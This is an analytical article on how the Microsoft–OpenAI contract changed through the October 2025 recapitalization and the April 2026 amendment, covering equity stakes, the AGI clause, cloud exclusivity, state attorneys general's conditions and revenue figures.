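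Microsoft could put pressure on OpenAI without leaving the talks. The Decoder's *OpenAI's restructuring stalls as talks with Microsoft over API access* summarized a later Financial Times report that the conversion would probably slip into 2026. By then OpenAI was discussing a valuation of $500 billion, at which each percentage point of equity would be worth $5 billion instead of $3 billion. The companies settled in October 2025 on a stake of roughly 27 percent for Microsoft. SoftBank paid the remaining $22.5 billion of its commitment on 26 December, according to SoftBank Group's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025), so it never had to decide whether to enforce the cut to its investment.

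## The October 2025 recapitalization and the April 2026 amendment

The memorandum of understanding that Microsoft and OpenAI signed on 11 September 2025 was nonbinding, so either company could still have left the talks. OpenAI notified California of the planned recapitalization on 10 and 13 October, according to the agreement it later signed with the California Attorney General (2025), so the companies had probably settled the main terms by then. They announced the final signed contract on 28 October and amended it in April 2026.

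The table compares the mid-2025 contract with the two later versions. The October and April terms come from the companies' joint announcements, except the size of the cap on revenue payments, which comes from a press report. Some of the mid-2025 terms come from testimony and unnamed sources.

| | Old contract (mid-2025) | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stake | Capped claim on profits, no shares | Roughly 27 percent of the company, worth about $135 billion | No change announced |
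| IP license | Models and products through 2030; exclusive, according to Nadella's testimony | Models and products through 2032, exclusive until AGI; research methods until verified AGI or 2030 | Models and products through 2032, non-exclusive; research methods not mentioned |
| Effect of AGI | Microsoft could reportedly lose access to new models | Microsoft keeps models and products but loses exclusivity, research rights and the revenue share | Revenue share no longer depends on it; AGI not mentioned |
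| Revenue share | Reportedly 20 percent of OpenAI's sales | Continues until a panel verifies AGI, with payments spread over a longer period | Same percentage through 2030, up to a total cap, reportedly $38 billion |
| Cloud rights | API only on Azure; right of first refusal on new capacity | API only on Azure until AGI; no right of first refusal; OpenAI buys $250 billion more of Azure services | All products on any cloud, but first on Azure |
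| Microsoft's own AGI work | Restricted, though reports disagree on how far | Allowed, alone or with partners; compute thresholds if it uses OpenAI's IP | No change announced |

### Microsoft's 27 percent

OpenAI calculated Microsoft's 27 percent stake on an "as-converted diluted basis", which counts all the shares that would exist if every holder turned convertible claims into stock. The stake's $135 billion value implies that the whole company is worth $500 billion.

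Without OpenAI's recent funding rounds, Microsoft would have held 32.5 percent of the company instead of 27 percent. New investors bought new shares in those rounds, which reduced every existing holder's percentage; Microsoft did not sell the difference. The size of the reduction implies that the new shares make up about 17 percent of the company.

The 32.5 percent is close to the 33 percent that OpenAI was reportedly offering in June. Microsoft may have settled near OpenAI's figure, far below the 49 percent at the top of the range the companies had discussed. It is unclear, however, whether the June figure already allowed for the new investors.

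The OpenAI Foundation, the renamed nonprofit, received a stake of about 26 percent, worth $130 billion, according to CalMatters (2025). This stake is almost as large as Microsoft's, although the nonprofit's target payment under the 2023 terms was about a fifteenth of Microsoft's. The nonprofit also gave up its claim to everything above the investors' profit caps, and its large stake presumably reflects the value of that claim. California agreed not to object on the condition that the exchange was fair or reasonable to the nonprofit from a financial point of view.

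### What AGI would still have changed

The October agreement removed the danger that had worried Microsoft most. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products now ran through 2032 and covered models developed after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". The companies did not specify the guardrails.

Microsoft's access to research IP would end when a panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. The companies defined research IP as the confidential methods used to develop models and systems. It also included models meant only for research or for use inside OpenAI. It did not include model architecture, model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), the code for running and fine-tuning models, or IP related to data centers, and Microsoft kept its rights to all of these.

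This distinction would matter if OpenAI built a very capable model and used it only internally, for example to speed up research. Once AGI had been verified, Microsoft could have sold OpenAI's released models but might have had no claim to the internal one. The short public definition leaves unclear how the rule about internal models fits with Microsoft's right to model weights.

An independent expert panel now had to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had achieved AGI. This protected Microsoft, which previously would have had to sue to challenge a declaration. But the companies did not announce who would sit on the panel, who would choose its members, what evidence it would examine or whether a court could review its decision. They also did not mention the older profit test, "sufficient AGI", so it is unclear whether that test still applied.

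Under the announced terms, the panel would act only after OpenAI declared AGI, and Microsoft had no way to request a ruling. Microsoft also had little reason to want one. OpenAI had a strong reason to declare AGI, because verification would end its payments to Microsoft, worth $10 billion a year on sales of $50 billion.

If OpenAI had declared AGI in 2028 and the panel had agreed, Copilot would have kept receiving OpenAI's new models until the end of 2032. Amazon and Google could have started selling access to the same models, OpenAI would have stopped sharing its revenue, and Microsoft's engineers would have lost access to OpenAI's newest research methods. If the panel had rejected the declaration, the contract would have continued as before.

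Microsoft also gained the right to pursue AGI alone or with other companies. If it used OpenAI's IP for this before AGI was declared, its models would be subject to "compute thresholds", presumably limits on the computing power used in training. The companies said these thresholds were significantly larger than the systems used to train leading models at the time, so they would not have limited Microsoft immediately.

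### The Azure commitment

OpenAI agreed to buy an additional $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on new computing capacity. Microsoft had already given up exclusivity on new capacity in January 2025. In October it kept the exclusive right to host the API, except for US national security customers, who could use any cloud. Fortune (2025) was therefore too broad in describing the change as Microsoft relinquishing its cloud exclusivity.

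The companies gave no timetable for the $250 billion. The commitment guaranteed Microsoft a great deal of business, but it also increased the risk that Microsoft would build data centers for a customer that was still losing money and might be unable to pay. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, reports that OpenAI accounted for 45 percent, or about $281 billion, of Microsoft's $625 billion backlog of cloud orders at the end of 2025.

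Microsoft's rights also no longer covered OpenAI's consumer hardware, and OpenAI could develop some products with other companies. These joint products still had to run on Azure if they were API products, but non-API products could run on any cloud. This rule became important when Amazon invested in OpenAI.

### The attorneys general's conditions

Delaware and California obtained overlapping commitments in return for not objecting to the recapitalization. The nonprofit alone appoints and can remove the PBC's directors. The nonprofit and the PBC have the same mission. According to the Delaware Department of Justice, the PBC's directors may consider only that mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security. This is stricter than the usual balancing rule for a PBC.

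The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require OpenAI to reduce risks and can halt the release of a model, even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Its chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the nonprofit's board but not on the PBC's. He can attend all of the PBC's board meetings and receives the same information as its directors.

California's agreement adds rules about how the nonprofit could lose control. The nonprofit's power comes from a special type of stock, Class N, and lasts until the nonprofit gives up that stock, which only its board can decide to do. The nonprofit must also notify the attorney general at least 21 days before it consents to a change of control, a change to the PBC's mission or a reduction of its own rights, and must reimburse the state's reasonable costs for reviewing the step. The notice gives California time to go to court, but the agreement does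 not give the attorney general a veto.

The terms also require the PBC to make senior staff available to meet California's officials every quarter, and to publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. The PBC must give the nonprofit the technology and staff it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides.

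Robert Weissman, co-president of the consumer group Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The conditions only partly address this concern. They require just two of the nonprofit's directors, including Kolter, to stay off the PBC's board, and OpenAI had a year to arrange this. The other directors can serve on both boards, so they may supervise their own decisions. California requires these directors to take annual training on their duties to the mission, but the PBC's compliance officer and outside lawyers provide it.

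The published conditions do not mention Microsoft. The committee supervises OpenAI and the companies it controls, which do not include Microsoft. If the committee halted a model's release, Microsoft's access to that model would depend on the contract and its undefined "safety guardrails".

### Amazon and the statement of February 2026

On 27 February 2026 OpenAI announced new funding and partners, including Amazon, Microsoft's largest competitor in cloud computing. Amazon planned to invest $50 billion, almost four times what Microsoft had invested since 2019. According to Foley, OpenAI planned to use 2 gigawatts of capacity on Trainium, Amazon's AI chip, and Amazon's cloud service AWS became the exclusive outside distributor of Frontier, OpenAI's platform for building and managing teams of AI agents.

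Microsoft and OpenAI published a joint statement the same day. OpenAI (2026) wrote that nothing in the day's announcements changed the terms between the two companies. The contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had reached it also stayed the same.

According to the statement, Microsoft remained the only cloud provider for "stateless" APIs, which keep no memory of earlier requests. Azure would host any such requests that came from OpenAI's work with Amazon. It would also continue to host OpenAI's own products, including Frontier, so AWS could distribute Frontier but apparently not host OpenAI's own version.

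The word "stateless" left room for disagreement. An agent that works on a task for hours has to remember what it has done, and a service that stores this memory is not stateless. OpenAI could argue that Amazon was free to host such a service. Microsoft could reply that the service still called OpenAI's models through an API, so it belonged on Azure under the October terms. The public record does not show how far the companies pursued this argument. Foley writes only that Microsoft "made some noises" about disputing the Amazon deal and did not take legal action.

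### The amendment of 27 April 2026

Two months later, the companies removed the cause of the dispute. Under the terms published by OpenAI (2026), OpenAI can offer all its products on any cloud. Microsoft remains its "primary cloud partner" and gets new products before other clouds do, except where it "cannot and chooses not to" provide what a product needs. Taken literally, that wording means Microsoft would lose its head start only if it were both unable and unwilling to meet those needs. Foley paraphrases the condition as unable or unwilling, which would make it easier for OpenAI to launch on another cloud first.

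The April 2026 amendment was at least the third revision of the partnership since the start of 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026). Foley notes that OpenAI already had deals with AWS and Google Cloud, so the amendment seemed to give Microsoft's formal approval to existing arrangements. But it also made a new change by ending Azure's exclusivity for OpenAI's API.

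Microsoft's license to OpenAI's models and products still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of its own revenue. OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 at the same percentage, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap.

Most commentators concluded from this wording that the AGI clause had ended. Foley wrote that it was gone, and Willison called it deceased. Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026) more cautiously called the phrase an "apparent reference" to the clause. The text published by OpenAI and Microsoft (2026) does not mention AGI, so the end of the clause is an inference.

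The October terms support this inference. Under them, verified AGI would have ended Microsoft's exclusive license, Azure's exclusive right to the API, the revenue share and Microsoft's access to research methods. In April the companies ended both forms of exclusivity and made the revenue share independent of technical progress. Only the research rights remain uncertain, because the April announcement covers "models and products" and does not mention research. If the companies did not change that term, Microsoft could still lose access to OpenAI's research methods before 2030 if the panel verifies AGI.

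Wes Miller, an analyst at the research firm Directions on Microsoft, told Foley that the amendment should distract regulators worried about Microsoft locking in customers. His colleague David Berry thought that both companies benefited when customers used models from several suppliers. He added that Microsoft was already reducing its exposure to OpenAI by working with Anthropic.

Coverage of Microsoft's annual report, whose audit is dated 29 July 2026, mentions no other revision that summer. CentrumXP's *Microsoft wyjawia, ile zarobił na partnerstwie z OpenAI* describes the April change that allowed OpenAI to work with Amazon, along with the 27 percent stake and $250 billion commitment from October.

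### The reported $38 billion cap

The companies did not publish the size of the cap. Reuters' *OpenAI, Microsoft agree to cap revenue-sharing at $38 billion, The Information reports* (2026) attributes the $38 billion figure to one unnamed person with knowledge of the arrangement, and Reuters could not immediately verify it. It is also unclear whether the total includes payments OpenAI made before April.

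If OpenAI paid 20 percent of its sales, it would reach a $38 billion cap after $190 billion in sales. It had apparently expected to pay $135 billion by 2030, which implies sales of roughly $675 billion. If that forecast was right, the payments would stop long before the contract ended. Business Chief's *OpenAI Caps Microsoft Revenue Share at US$38bn* describes the previous payments as uncapped, which is further evidence that the $92 billion limit did not apply to them.

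Microsoft did not necessarily give up the full difference of $97 billion, because OpenAI might have missed its sales forecast, and under the October terms a verified declaration of AGI would have ended the payments. Microsoft exchanged a larger but less certain income for a smaller one that a declaration of AGI could not stop, and it no longer had to share its own revenue with OpenAI. OpenAI, which was preparing for a possible stock market listing, could show investors a limit on one of its largest costs.

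### What Microsoft earns from OpenAI

Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion in revenue from OpenAI in the fiscal year to June 2026, about 7 percent of its $331.8 billion total. OpenAI still owed Microsoft $6.0 billion at the end of June, according to Prior.

In the next quarter, which ended on 30 September, OpenAI brought in $10 billion, or about 11 percent of Microsoft's revenue, up from a quarterly average of about $6 billion in the previous fiscal year. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) notes that this was more than Microsoft made from Xbox, from search and advertising, or from Windows PC licensing and Surface devices. *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026) reports an estimate, based on the company's filings, that OpenAI accounts for around 70 percent of Microsoft's AI revenue.

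These sales are separate from gains on Microsoft's investment. In its annual report, Microsoft recorded a net gain of $6.5 billion from investments in OpenAI, mostly from the recapitalization, after losses of $4.8 billion the year before. When new investors pay a high price for shares, an older holder owns a smaller part of a richer company, and accounting rules can require it to record a gain even though it has received no cash. At the end of June, Microsoft's balance sheet carried its OpenAI stake and all other investments accounted for the same way at a combined $12.0 billion, so the stake's $135 billion value does not appear there.

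The $24.1 billion combines payments for Azure with the revenue share, and Microsoft did not publish a split. 24matins' *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (2026) also describes the details of the $10 billion as unclear. At $10 billion a quarter, Microsoft would receive about $40 billion from OpenAI in one year, more than the revenue share could bring in over its remaining life under the reported cap. If Microsoft's income from OpenAI stays at that level through 2030, most of it must come from Azure, which requires Microsoft to build and run data centers.
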